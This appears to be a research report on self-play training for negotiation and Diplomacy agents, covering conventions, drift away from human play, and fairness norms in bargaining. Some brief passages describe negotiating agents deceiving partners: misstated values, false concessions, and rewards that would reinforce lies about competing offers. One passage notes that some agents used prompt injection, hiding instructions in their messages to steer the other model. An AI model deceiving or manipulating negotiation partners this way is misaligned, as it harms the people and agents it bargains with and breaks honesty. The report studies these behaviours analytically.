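Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, worked on the partner itself. They call the learning agent Alice and the practice partner Bob. To teach Bob to resist tactics such as badgering, their method looks for conversations in which Alice did something he found surprising. Each conversation gets the score

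$$s = \min_t \log p(x_t)$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability that Bob's model gave to Alice's move at turn *t*, given the conversation up to that point. The score depends on her single least expected move. An expert then takes over Bob's side of the 500 lowest-scoring conversations and plays them to the end. Bob retrains on the results, and Alice goes back to practising with him.

The expert could be a person, and Kwon and colleagues estimate that 50 people could supply 500 of these continuations in about ten minutes. In the experiments, however, the expert was another imitation model, trained on the full set of human conversations from 2017, while Alice and Bob had started with a deliberately limited part of that set. Lewis and colleagues had also used an imitation of the full data as a practice partner, and their agents still learned to repeat demands. So the experiments show that a better-informed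 partner can restrain an aggressive learner, but not that it would teach the learner how people react to a machine.

In the evaluation, each of 101 people bargained with all of the agents, using dialogue acts instead of free text. The agent trained with the improved partner did better relative to the person than an agent trained on a mixture of reward and imitation, and it reached agreement more often than one trained on reward alone. On average, every agent, including the expert, still scored below its human partners. Kwon and colleagues suggest that people bargain harder than the 2017 conversations imply.

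Participants rated the new agent and the mixed one as the fairest and most effective, and were most willing to have either represent them. They also rated the new agent the biggest pushover. These ratings are the most direct evidence from this period that people found a trained negotiator acceptable, though the researchers report them only in charts.

Kwon and colleagues use the share of Pareto-optimal deals to measure how equitable an agent is. This is misleading, because a rising share means that the players waste less, not that they divide the gains more fairly. In one of the paper's examples, the new agent takes the book, the ball and two of the three hats, leaving the simulated expert with one hat. The agent scores 9 and the expert scores 2. The deal is Pareto optimal, but few people would call it fair.

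### Language models that practise with copies of themselves

All these agents learned to write from a few thousand conversations. A large language model writes fluently before it practices bargaining, so it might avoid both the drift in language and the poor tactics.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on Deal or No Deal. They gave each player a reward of

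$$X + wY$$

where *X* is the player's own score and *Y* is the partner's. With *w* = 0 this is the original game. With *w* = 1 the players share a common goal, and with *w* = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss.

The training was self-play in the strict sense, since both players were the same model and both improved. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers then trained it to imitate the conversations that had scored above average. They also recruited people through Mechanical Turk to play 1,175 games with versions of the model. These workers earned $0.20 per point in the original game, so unlike the workers who supplied the 2017 conversations, they lost money if they walked away from an acceptable offer.

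| Goal | Partner | Score before training | Best score in training | Deals before training | Deals after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Own score | People | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Joint score | Copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Joint score | People | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Self-play greatly improved GPT-3.5's results with people, but from a very low starting point. Before training, the model often invented items, lost track of its item values or entered an impossible division. After training, its results with people in the original game were almost the same as those of the 2017 imitation model, which averaged 4.7 points and reached a deal equally often. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different participants and pay, but it suggests that self-play brought GPT-3.5 to about the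 level of a simple behavioural clone.

Liao and colleagues found that the model's scores with people rose with more rounds of training because it completed more games. It did not get more out of each one: when they excluded games without a deal, the correlation between training rounds and score fell from 0.29 to −0.04. Only 49% of its games with people in the original version ended in a Pareto-optimal deal. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items, but had not learned negotiating tactics. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes the same gap as a general difficulty. A model can format all its moves correctly and still accept an irrational deal, so the reward has to cover both formatting and the quality of the deal.

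Some deals failed because people made mistakes. Liao and colleagues saw players skim long messages and then enter the wrong division, though they attribute these mistakes partly to the model's overly long messages.

In a further experiment, they first trained GPT-3.5 on games generated by the stronger GPT-4 and then added self-play. Its average score with people in the original game rose from 4.2 to 5.8 over two rounds, then dropped to 3.6 in the third. In that third round, its score against its own copy fell only from 5.8 to 5.6. Part of the drop with people may be chance, but the self-play scores alone gave almost no warning of it.

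The strictly competitive version failed more clearly. Copies of the model reached agreement with each other more often as training went on, but in preliminary games with people, the model failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time. It had learned to enter the items that the *other* player should receive. If both copies do this, their entries still add up to the whole pool, so the game accepts the deal. But a person enters their own share, so the model enters the same items, the entries conflict, and both players get zero.

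This is a convention of the kind that makes self-play agents incompatible with outsiders, and here it arose in a model that already knew English. Liao and colleagues trace it to the small number of games that ended in agreement, which left the training with few examples to copy, some of them successful for bad reasons. (The lost deals matter less for the score than they would in the original game, because a failed negotiation and an evenly matched one are both worth zero when the game is strictly competitive.)

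The evidence on deception is more encouraging, though limited. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 flag messages that misstated the player's values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted an agreement. In the original game, the share of flagged messages fell from 27% to 6% over training. But the measure combines lies with honest mistakes, and the model made many mistakes at first. It would also miss the false concessions seen in 2017 if the agent asked for a worthless item without claiming to value it. All the flagged messages came from self-play, so they don't show how honest the model was with people.

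### Harder bargaining and partners who can refuse

More recent work has trained language models to push for better terms. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from a seller played by a fixed copy of the same model. If the buyer's budget is *B*, the seller's cost is *C* and they agree on a price *P*, the buyer's reward is

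$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $35 earns the buyer a reward of 0.75. Failing to reach a deal earns zero, and offering more than the budget earns −1. The software prevents the seller from accepting a price below its cost, so the buyer can't win by persuading the seller to sell at a loss.

At first, the buyer opened with offers close to its full budget. Within about 12 rounds of training it had learned to open very low, and between rounds 12 and 20 many negotiations ended in deadlock. The 2017 agents had met similar refusals from people, but this buyer met them during training, when it could still learn from them. Liu and colleagues report that it then combined low opening offers with persuasion and concessions, and that its deals recovered. It got better prices than models more than ten times its size, including from stronger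 sellers it had not met in training and from sellers instructed to be hostile.

A partner that can refuse seems to be an important improvement on the simulated bargainers of 2017. But these results come only from language models negotiating with each other. The seller began as the same model as the buyer, which had opened by offering nearly all its money, so the seller may be easier to bargain with than a person. The reward depends only on the price and the rules of the exchange, so training would reinforce a false claim about a competing offer if it lowered the price.

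In the largest recent trial, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents instead of training them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes this competition. The agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and played about 120,000 negotiations against each other over a rental agreement, a job offer and the price of a chair. The researchers had another model rate how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and an interest in the other side's needs.

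Warmer agents reached deals more often. In the rental and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, they also earned more points overall, despite earning fewer per deal. Agents with more dominant instructions claimed more value when they got a deal. The 2017 agents faced much the same trade-off with people, but here both negotiators were language models. Some other successful tactics wouldn't work on people, such as prompt injection, in which an agent hides instructions in its message to try to make the other model follow them.

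Vaccaro and colleagues also had the language models rate their satisfaction with each negotiation in a questionnaire, and models that dealt with warmer agents reported more satisfaction. To find out whether people would respond similarly, the researchers had 259 people complete 1,550 negotiations with the agents. They estimate that a reliable ranking would take at least 100 human negotiations per agent, so 1,550 is enough to rank about 15 agents. They were still collecting data when they published.

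They found a correlation of 0.54 between people's and agents' satisfaction scores, and take it as a sign that the results on warmth extend to people. But each point in their chart plots one human participant's satisfaction against that of the agents they faced. The correlation therefore seems to show that people who enjoyed their negotiations tended to face agents that also gave high ratings. It doesn't establish that people prefer the same agents that other models prefer.

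## Why did Diplomacy bots trained by self-play do badly among other players?

During self-play in Diplomacy, copies of one learning agent played all seven powers. The resulting bots were hard to beat when they played most of the powers, but a single bot among other players often did no better than average. This seems to be mainly because each bot had learned ways of cooperating that only its copies shared, though weak tactics also contributed.

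### The first sign, in DipNet

Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet to imitate people, then trained a copy of it further by self-play for about 20,000 updates, with rewards for gaining supply centres and for the final result. When one self-play DipNet played against six imitation-trained copies, it won 14.0% of games. When one imitation-trained copy played against six self-play copies, it won only 6.2% and was defeated in more than half.

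Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) describe this version as stronger among self-play agents and weaker among imitators of humans. The original figures support only the first claim. Seven identical players would each win at most 14.3% of games on average, so this version's 14.0% win rate against six imitators is no worse than a seventh imitator's would be.

Two groups later repeated the test using scores instead of wins. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, found that the self-play version scored 15.1% among six clones, while one clone among six self-play copies scored 8.3%. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, got 18.9% and 6.7% in the same two tests. They also tested the self-play version among six copies of a better imitator of humans, where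 it scored 10.5%, slightly below the original clone's 11.6%. So self-play gained DipNet little or nothing among imitators, but it made a group of DipNet's copies much harder for an outsider to play against.

The self-play version also cooperated less effectively. Paquette and colleagues counted how often a bot ordered a unit to support another power's unit, and how often that support was effective, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without it. Self-play raised the share of support orders that went to other powers from 7.4% to 9.1%, but the share of these that were effective fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. Effective support for other powers therefore fell from about 0.75% of all support orders to 0.48%. In human no-press games it was about 1.1%.

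Those counts come from games in which all seven players were copies of the same bot. The copies were less useful even to each other, so a failure to understand unfamiliar players can't explain the drop. Paquette and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, where simple reinforcement learning methods also tend not to learn to cooperate.

Anthony and colleagues repeated this kind of training with a better network. The agent's score among six imitators rose for about three million steps of experience and then gradually declined. When two powers were close enough to attack each other, self-play agents left each other alone less often than the imitators did. Whether two powers were at peace on one turn also became less predictive of whether they would be at peace on the next.

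### How DORA learned

These agents had all started from human play. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration) from scratch, with no human games.

A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a turn, where an action is a complete set of orders for all of that player's units. To cope with this, DORA uses two neural networks. A proposal network generates plausible actions for each player, and a value network estimates each player's expected final score from a given position.

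On each turn of a practice game, DORA draws 250 actions per player from the proposal network and keeps the 50 most probable. It then looks for an approximate equilibrium in a small game where each player can choose only from these candidates and the value network scores the resulting positions.

DORA searches for the equilibrium using regret matching. Over 256 rounds, it adds up how much better or worse each candidate action would have done than the player's current mixture. This running total is the candidate's regret. In the next round, the player chooses among the candidates with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. If three candidates have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, their probabilities become 75%, 25% and zero. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of these mixtures approaches an equilibrium. This isn't guaranteed with seven players, though the method had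 already worked well in poker and in earlier Diplomacy bots.

A good action would never become a candidate if the proposal network gave it a very low probability, so DORA also searches for overlooked actions. It takes one of a player's likely actions, picks a place on the map and gives random new orders to that player's units nearby. During training, it tests about 1,000 of these variations against the other players' current mixtures. If the best one improves the player's expected score by more than 0.04, DORA adds it to the candidates and computes the equilibrium again. Changing neighbouring units together makes sense because an attack and its support are only useful together.

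DORA then plays an action from the equilibrium, or occasionally a random candidate, and trains both networks on the result. The proposal network learns to predict the equilibrium probabilities, so the actions that did well are more likely to come up next time. The value network learns from the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V(s) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma\sum_{a}\sigma(a)V(f(s,a))\right)$$

Here *s* is the current position and *a* is a combination of actions, one for each player. σ(*a*) is the probability of that combination in the equilibrium, and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the position it leads to. *r* is the reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and α sets the size of the update. For example, suppose a position's estimated value is 0.20, the equilibrium leads to positions worth 0.30 on average, and there is no immediate reward or discount. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves to 0.21.

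Every term in this update depends on how copies of DORA play. A position that relies on a neighbour's support will have a high value if DORA's copies reliably give that support, whether or not other players would.

Self-play from scratch works in two-player Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with. Playing France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% against five people who ranked between 1st and 29th in this variant on webdiplomacy.net and could play as many practice games as they liked first. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and well over half as France, which is the much harder side. Self-play from scratch can therefore learn to coordinate many units, at least when they all belong to the same player.

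### One against six

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues compared DORA with bots based on human play, including SearchBot, built by Gray and colleagues. SearchBot starts with a clone trained on the moves of above-average players in about 46,000 online games. On each turn, it takes the actions to which the clone gives the highest probability for each player and uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among them. It assumes everyone will play like the clone afterwards. SearchBot improves on human play one turn at a time, without self-play training.

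SearchBot did well in 116 anonymous games against people on webdiplomacy.net, scoring 26.6% (standard error 3.2 points) and ranking 17th out of 901 no-press players on the site. This makes it a reasonable stand-in for strong, human-like opponents, though it is still a bot.

The other important comparison was with an agent trained in almost the same way as DORA but starting from networks that had learned from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues call it HumanDNVI-NPU; this report calls it the human-start agent. Each cell in the table gives the average score of one copy of the row's agent playing against six copies of the column's agent.

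| Lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

SearchBot does very well among DipNets, and DipNet does very badly among SearchBots, as expected if SearchBot is simply the stronger player. The human-start agent is stronger than SearchBot in the same way.

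DORA and SearchBot don't fit this pattern. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, and one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%, both below an equal share of 14.3%. If the two agents differed only in skill, the stronger one should have scored above 14.3% when it was alone. The same is true of DORA and the human-start agent, which scored 2.2% and 3.2%.

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained a second DORA by the same method, changing only the random numbers used in training. One copy of the first DORA playing against six of the second scored 7.5%, even less than it had scored among SearchBots. One copy of the second against six of the first scored 3.2%. The researchers conclude that separate runs may converge to different equilibria, and that DORA plays well within an equilibrium very different from the one humans play.

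Computing a new equilibrium each turn does not by itself cause this problem. Gray and colleagues averaged the strategies from two separate runs of SearchBot's equilibrium calculation to check whether the runs were compatible. The average was about as close to an equilibrium as each strategy was alone. But both runs used the same human clone to suggest actions and predict the rest of the game. Two DORAs lack this shared starting point because each has learned its own proposals and its own estimates of a position's value.

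### Two ways to take Munich

Support orders show how two groups of competent players can be incompatible. A support order helps only if it names the move the other unit makes. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that players who want to attack together must therefore agree on who attacks and who supports, and each choice can be stable.

Suppose Germany has an unsupported army in Munich, and France and Italy have armies next door in Burgundy and Tyrolia. Either France or Italy can take Munich with the other's support, but not alone. If both attack, all three armies are equally strong and nobody gets in. If both give support, nobody moves.

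Say that taking Munich is worth 2 points, and that helping to weaken Germany is worth 1. (These values are only for illustration.) The payoffs, with France's first, are:

| | Italy attacks | Italy supports France |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **France supports Italy** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two conventions are stable. Either France attacks Munich with Italy's support, or Italy attacks it with France's. Under the first, Italy might prefer to take Munich itself, but if it attacked too, it would get 0 instead of 1. France would also get 0 if it switched to giving support. The same is true of the second convention with the roles reversed.

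A bot from a group that settled on the first convention might join a game with six bots from a group that settled on the second. If it plays France, it attacks at the same time as Italy, and both attacks fail. If it plays Italy, it supports a French army that isn't moving because that army is supporting Italy. It gets nothing in either role, even though it is playing correctly by its own group's convention.

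If the same happens wherever two players could cooperate, the newcomer can work with none of the other six players, while each of them can still work with five others. The newcomer therefore falls behind even if nobody deliberately attacks it, and because the total score is fixed, the others share what it loses.

Picking at random wouldn't help much. In a third equilibrium, the players choose at random, each attacking with probability 2/3 and supporting with probability 1/3. Their orders match in only 4/9 of cases, and each player averages 2/3 of a point, less than the supporting player gets under a convention. One bot also can't easily change the convention. Attacking is better for France only if Italy supports at least a third of the time, so a lone bot with the opposite habit gives the rest of the group little reason to change.

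Real Diplomacy has many more of these choices, because players also have to agree on which province to attack, when, and which neighbour to attack first.

### Starting from human play

One remedy is to start self-play from a model trained to imitate human players, so that it begins with human conventions. An agent trained this way did much better, scoring 36.3% among six SearchBots compared with DORA's 11.0%. But it reached that score after only 50,000 updates, and further training made it worse.

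Bakhtin and colleagues tried two versions of the training. In the better one, the frozen human clone proposed every candidate action during the practice games. Training also produced a new proposal network, but the agent used it only after training ended. In the other version, the practice games used the new network as it was updated, so later games could contain actions the clone would never have proposed.

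| Source of actions in practice games | Updates | Score among six DipNets | Score among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen human clone | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| Frozen human clone | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| Frozen human clone | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |
| Network that keeps learning | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| Network that keeps learning | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |

Each score has a standard error of 2 to 2.6 points, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance. The fall from 36.3% to 28.4% is hard to explain by chance, and all four series of scores decline.

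Limiting the agent to human-proposed actions slowed the drift but did not stop it. Even if every action is one a person might choose, self-play can still change how often the agent chooses each one and what it expects to happen next. In the Munich example, attacking and giving support are both ordinary human orders, so an agent could switch from the human convention to the opposite one without making a move that people don't make.

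The researchers' 2022 paper measured the drift more directly, by checking how often an agent's most probable orders matched the orders people gave in about 630 games held back from training. Both DORA and an agent that began as a human clone, but whose proposal network kept learning, moved away from human play during training. Self-play therefore doesn't simply build on what an agent starts with, and the agent can lose a human convention if nothing rewards keeping it.

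Anthony and colleagues had already found signs of this with a different training method, best response policy iteration. On each turn, their agent samples candidate actions, estimates how well each would do against sampled actions from the other players, and picks the best. The network then learns to imitate these choices, and the process repeats with the improved network. Every agent started as a human clone, but the researchers varied where the candidates came from during training. The table shows the range of scores for the three main variants of each kind. The "trained bots" are a mixture of the final agents from all these experiments.

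| Source of candidate actions | Score among six DipNets | Score among six trained bots |
|---|---|---|
| Original human clone only | 24.7–27.3% | 8.5–9.8% |
| Half clone, half latest network | 19.4–23.9% | 12.5–17.6% |
| Latest network only | 13.2–14.3% | 9.7–17.4% |

Agents that relied only on their own latest network were no better than average among DipNets, though two of the three did well among other trained bots. Those that kept using moves suggested by the clone did far better among DipNets but poorly among the trained bots. These agents can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, because which one does best depends on the other players. Anthony and colleagues suggest that the clone's moves keep an agent close to DipNet's style, which helps it play alongside DipNet.

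The mixed version scored about as well among trained bots as agents that used only the latest network, and it scored well above average among DipNets. Anthony and colleagues did not test it with human players, so the only evidence about human play comes from DipNet, a fairly weak imitation of it.

### DORA among people

The tests described so far used bots in place of people. For their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues retrained DORA and entered it in a tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had one bot and six people. The players knew that one of their opponents was a bot but not which one, and they were paid by the hour regardless of results, which reduced the incentive to collude.

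Over 50 games, DORA averaged 13%, with a standard error of 3 points. It ranked 32nd by Elo rating among the 43 participants, including the tournament's four bots, who played at least five games. The Elo ratings adjust for the strength of the opponents and for which power each player was given.

DORA's score of 13% among people was less than half a standard error below the equal share of 14.3%, so it played about as well as an average member of a mixed group. That is still a poor result, given that the same method had produced a bot that beat the best players in the world at the two-player version. SearchBot had scored about twice as much against people, although in a different pool of players and under different conditions.

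Three expert players also reviewed the bots' games without knowing which bot was which. Each expert saw seven of DORA's games, one for each power. They disagreed about some of the other bots, but all three thought DORA was weak, and they made similar comments about how it treated other players. One said that it picked fights with no sign of the support it needed to win them, and failed to help potential allies in useful ways. Another said that it attacked too many people at once without considering that they would turn against it. The third complained that DORA, playing France, had attacked Italy, its only ally.

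This third expert was more positive about the bot's signals, saying that it tried to cooperate and that its support orders were "pretty good", but that it misjudged what people were likely to do, including how vindictive they could be. One would expect this from a bot that learned to cooperate with partners who play differently from people.

The experts also made criticisms unrelated to cooperation, describing strange openings when playing Russia, poor defence when playing Turkey and "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone".

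### Was DORA simply weak?

These blunders suggest that DORA's trouble with other players may have had little to do with conventions, and that it may simply have known too little about the seven-player game.

There is good evidence that DORA could have been stronger. Seven-player games were four to five times longer than two-player ones and needed much more computation per turn, so Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller network and left the search for overlooked actions out of the first stage of training. In a separate test, they trained an agent from scratch without this search for 300,000 updates. It scored 3.5% among six SearchBots and 13.6% among six DipNets. After another 60,000 updates with the search, it scored 8.0% and 21.9%. The agent had still played only against copies of itself, so these gains are unlikely to have come from learning human conventions. Most of them probably came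 from better tactics, and a more thorough version of DORA might have scored above 14.3% among SearchBots.

The researchers describe a game that shows why the search matters. An earlier version of the two-player agent, playing France, had an army in Tyrolia next to Austria's supply centres. Austria had more than four million valid actions, and just two of them would push the army out and cut off its escape to the east. The agent had not considered either one, so it thought its position was strong and moved another of its units into the only province where the army could have retreated. The human opponent spotted the right orders, and France lost the army. No ally was involved, and no convention would have helped. (The final two-player DORA does find these orders.)

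A comparison with a simpler bot also shows that DORA had considerable skill but couldn't make full use of it among some players. The simpler bot imitated human play, using the same type of network as DORA and no search. Among six SearchBots, it scored just 2.1% to DORA's 11.0%, but among six DipNets it scored 23.4%, about the same as DORA's 22.8%.

General weakness cannot explain the one-against-six results as a whole. SearchBot scored only 1.1% among six DORAs, but it should have done well if DORA were merely a poor player. The human-start agent's score of 3.2% among six DORAs is even better evidence. Its human data might have made it a better tactician as well as teaching it human conventions, which would explain why it did so much better than DORA among SearchBots, but a better tactician should also have beaten the DORAs.

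A narrower kind of weakness is harder to rule out. DORA's networks learned only from positions in games between copies of DORA. Other players may lead the game into positions that those copies never reached, where the networks' estimates could be badly wrong. Two separately trained DORAs would have this problem with each other too, so both could score below an equal share even if they had no conflicting conventions about who attacks and who supports. Bakhtin and colleagues did not report how often a lone DORA's support orders matched its neighbours' moves, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

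The two problems probably occurred together, since players with different conventions also produce unfamiliar positions, but they need different remedies. Practice in a wider range of positions could make an agent's estimates more reliable. It would not tell the agent whether a neighboring Italian player expects to attack Munich or to support the attack. The rules allow both, so the agent can learn this only from evidence about that player's group.

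## Did the bots lack human conventions or human fairness norms?

DORA's results suggest that it mainly lacked human conventions. Facebook's negotiators, by contrast, wrote ordinary English and followed most bargaining conventions, but they had learned to press demands that people would refuse. It is less certain that people refused because they thought the demands were unfair.

Missing conventions and missing fairness norms need different remedies. An agent can learn a convention from information about what people do, but that information gives a reward-maximising agent no reason to be fair unless people respond to unfairness in ways that reduce its reward.

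### Conventions and self-interest

The best-known account of conventions comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* built on the work of David Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who must row in time with each other to move at all. They fall into a rhythm without promising anything, since each gains by matching the other. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) explains that Lewis used game theory to define such coordination problems, and that conventions are possible wherever a group faces one.

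A convention can still favour one side. In the Munich example, a convention under which France always attacks gives France 2 points and Italy 1, but Italy would not score more by departing from it.

Suppose Italy attacks anyway, to stop France from getting the better share. Both attacks fail, so Italy gives up 1 point and France loses 2. If Italy attacks because it thinks the arrangement is unfair, this is costly punishment. France could know the convention perfectly and still fail to predict the attack.

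### Learning a convention from a few examples

Lerer and Peysakhovich taught agents an existing group's convention by adding a second goal to self-play: giving high probability to actions observed in that group. In simplified notation, training maximises

$$J(\pi) + c\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi(s,a)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy π, *D* is the set of observed situations and actions, and *c* is the weight on the observations.

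The observations only have to steer self-play towards the right equilibrium, and the agent can learn the rest of the game through self-play. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), a follow-up to this work, describes the effect as a larger "basin of attraction", meaning that training reaches the desired convention from more starting points.

A few examples can be enough to teach agents a convention. In the traffic simulation, 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents, led new agents to drive on the correct side. Imitating those 20 observations without self-play did not produce a competent driver.

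Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a simple language game. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and can send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who must then go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and agents from separate training runs could not understand each other. A speaker could learn the existing code by imitation alone, because it only has to match three goals to three symbols. A listener also has to learn to move around, and imitation alone failed badly. Adding a fairly small number of observations to self-play worked for both roles.

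In the third test, a version of the Stag Hunt, one convention was better for both agents. The two agents move around a grid containing two plants and a stag. Stepping on a plant earns an agent 1 point. If both step on the stag at the same time, each earns 5, but an agent that gets there alone earns nothing. Hunting earns little early in training because the partner hasn't learned to hunt yet, so agents trained by ordinary self-play learned to collect plants and never learned to hunt together. The researchers had to change the rewards during training to create partners that hunted. New agents that trained with the original rewards and a moderate number of observations of these hunters often learned to hunt with them.

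The observed groups in these experiments were all other trained agents, so the results don't show how many examples of human behaviour an agent would need. The agents kept training on the observations throughout, whereas the human-start Diplomacy agent only began with human play and then drifted away from it.

Lerer and Peysakhovich limit their claims to situations where nobody gains by abandoning cooperation. They assume that the existing group is playing an equilibrium in which each player's policy is a best response from every situation, including rare ones. A player who gives up points to punish a partner does not fit this assumption, at least if points are all that player cares about. The policies also depend only on what an agent can currently observe, so an agent cannot retaliate for an earlier betrayal unless its effects are still visible.

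### The ultimatum game

Economists study costly punishment with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Güth and Kocher (2013) remark in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that take-it-or-leave-it offers are "probably as old as mankind". According to Wikipedia's *Ultimatum game*, Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiments in 1982.

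Suppose the players are dividing 10 points in whole numbers. A responder who cares only about points will accept 1, because rejecting the offer yields 0. A proposer who expects this will demand 9.

People play differently. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected offers less often when their share was larger or when there was more money to divide. They were less willing to accept when they had to state in advance which offers they would take.

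The rejections are the clearest evidence of a fairness norm. In a game that the players won't repeat, a responder gains no money by rejecting an offer and can't teach the proposer to offer more next time. The offers are harder to interpret. A proposer may give away 40% because it seems fair or because a lower offer might be rejected. Both motives probably matter, since people give less in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, but usually still give something.

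Humans also have no single standard for an agent to learn. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders behaved differently in different parts of the world, though proposers did not. With one exception, standard measures of cultural traits could not explain the differences. What counts as an acceptable share may therefore be partly a local convention, even though people give up money to uphold it.

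### What a reward-maximiser learns from refusals

The following acceptance rates are invented, but they follow the general pattern of the experimental results. An agent proposes how to divide 10 points, and people become less likely to accept as it demands more for itself.

| Agent's demand | Chance that a person accepts | Agent's average score | Person's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 4.75 | 4.75 |
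| 6 | 85% | 5.10 | 3.40 |
| 7 | 65% | 4.55 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 40% | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 20% | 1.80 | 0.20 |

The agent's best demand is 6, which earns it 5.1 points on average. An agent that trains with a partner who accepts everything will learn to demand 9, which will earn it only 1.8 points from people. Their average also falls, from 3.4 points to 0.2, so they lose almost as much as the agent does.

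The agent that demands 6 has only learned how often people say no, and it would switch to 9 if it met people who always said yes. Someone watching it play might find it fairly reasonable and have no way to tell that it hasn't learned a fairness norm.

A simulated partner also has to match which offers people refuse, as well as how often they refuse. If it rejected offers at random 16% of the time, the rate at which people rejected them in the experiments, a demand of 9 would seem to be worth an average of 0.84 × 9 = 7.56 points, and the agent would still learn to make it. Training the partner on records of human play may not correct this mistake, because people seldom make extreme demands and the records therefore contain few examples of how others respond to them.

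Another problem with self-play from scratch is that it tends to remove refusals. If copies of one agent play both roles, the responder gets at least 1 point by accepting a positive offer and nothing by rejecting it, so training makes rejection less likely. As rejections become rarer, the proposer gets more points by demanding more, until it takes nearly everything. Both copies are then playing well by the standards of the training, but neither has trained with a partner who would rather get nothing than 1 point.

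### Why people refused the negotiators

Facebook's negotiators resemble the agent that learned to demand 9, because their practice partner also usually gave in. Walking away from a stubborn bargainer is consistent with costly punishment.

But it also fits impatience, and anger at a partner whose messages made no sense. Unlike a responder in the ultimatum game, who sees one offer and makes one decision, a person talking to the negotiator might have read the same sentence four times, or seen "Deal" followed by terms they had never agreed to. They could have left because they were tired of the conversation, even if the terms were acceptable.

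The private item values make the fairness explanation harder to test. In the ultimatum game, a responder who receives 2 of 10 points knows that the proposer is keeping 8. In Deal or No Deal, a person left with two books and a ball could not tell whether the program was getting 5 points or 10. It was easier to judge how the program negotiated than how fairly the items were split, and people may consider a refusal to listen unfair in itself.

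The later agents that He and colleagues trained to seek equal scores reached deals about as often as pairs of people. This fits the fairness explanation, but an agent with that goal also has less reason to keep repeating a demand, so the terms and the conversation probably improved together. A better test would offer people the same division after a conversation with either a responsive partner or one that repeated itself. The division would be the likely cause if people refused equally often in both cases, but the partner's manner would matter more if they refused mainly after the repetitive conversation.

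More examples of human bargaining might have stopped the negotiation bots from misusing "Deal" and "I agree", but would not have made a person accept a poor offer.

### Retaliation against DORA

One expert who reviewed DORA's Diplomacy games also raised the possibility of punishment, writing that DORA did not seem to "account for vindictiveness over always playing best". Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with the expert's comment on a game in which DORA, playing Turkey, repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another expert said that DORA tended to annoy many players and did badly as a result.

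DORA's method largely excludes vindictiveness, because its equilibrium calculation assumes that every player is trying to maximise their own expected score. A person playing Russia might attack Turkey for betraying them the year before, even if the attack would lower Russia's expected score, but the calculation gives Russia no reason to do so.

That attack could come from a fairness motive, but retaliation can also be sound strategy. A player who lets one attack pass may invite another, and a neighbour who has just attacked is a poor choice of ally. Russia may not have been retaliating, since neighbours like Russia and Turkey have plenty of reasons to fight over territory. The expert's wording suggests that people were retaliating when a different move would have been better for them, but the published comments don't analyse the moves.

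The tournament's rules make it less likely that players took revenge to build a reputation across several games, because all players were anonymous during the games. Deterrence could still help a player within a game, though, because the organisers did not announce a fixed final turn. From 1909 to 1912 on the game's calendar, each year began with a 20% chance that the game would end immediately, and this rose to 40% in 1913, so players usually had later turns to consider. Players were paid by the hour, so revenge might lower their score but not their pay.

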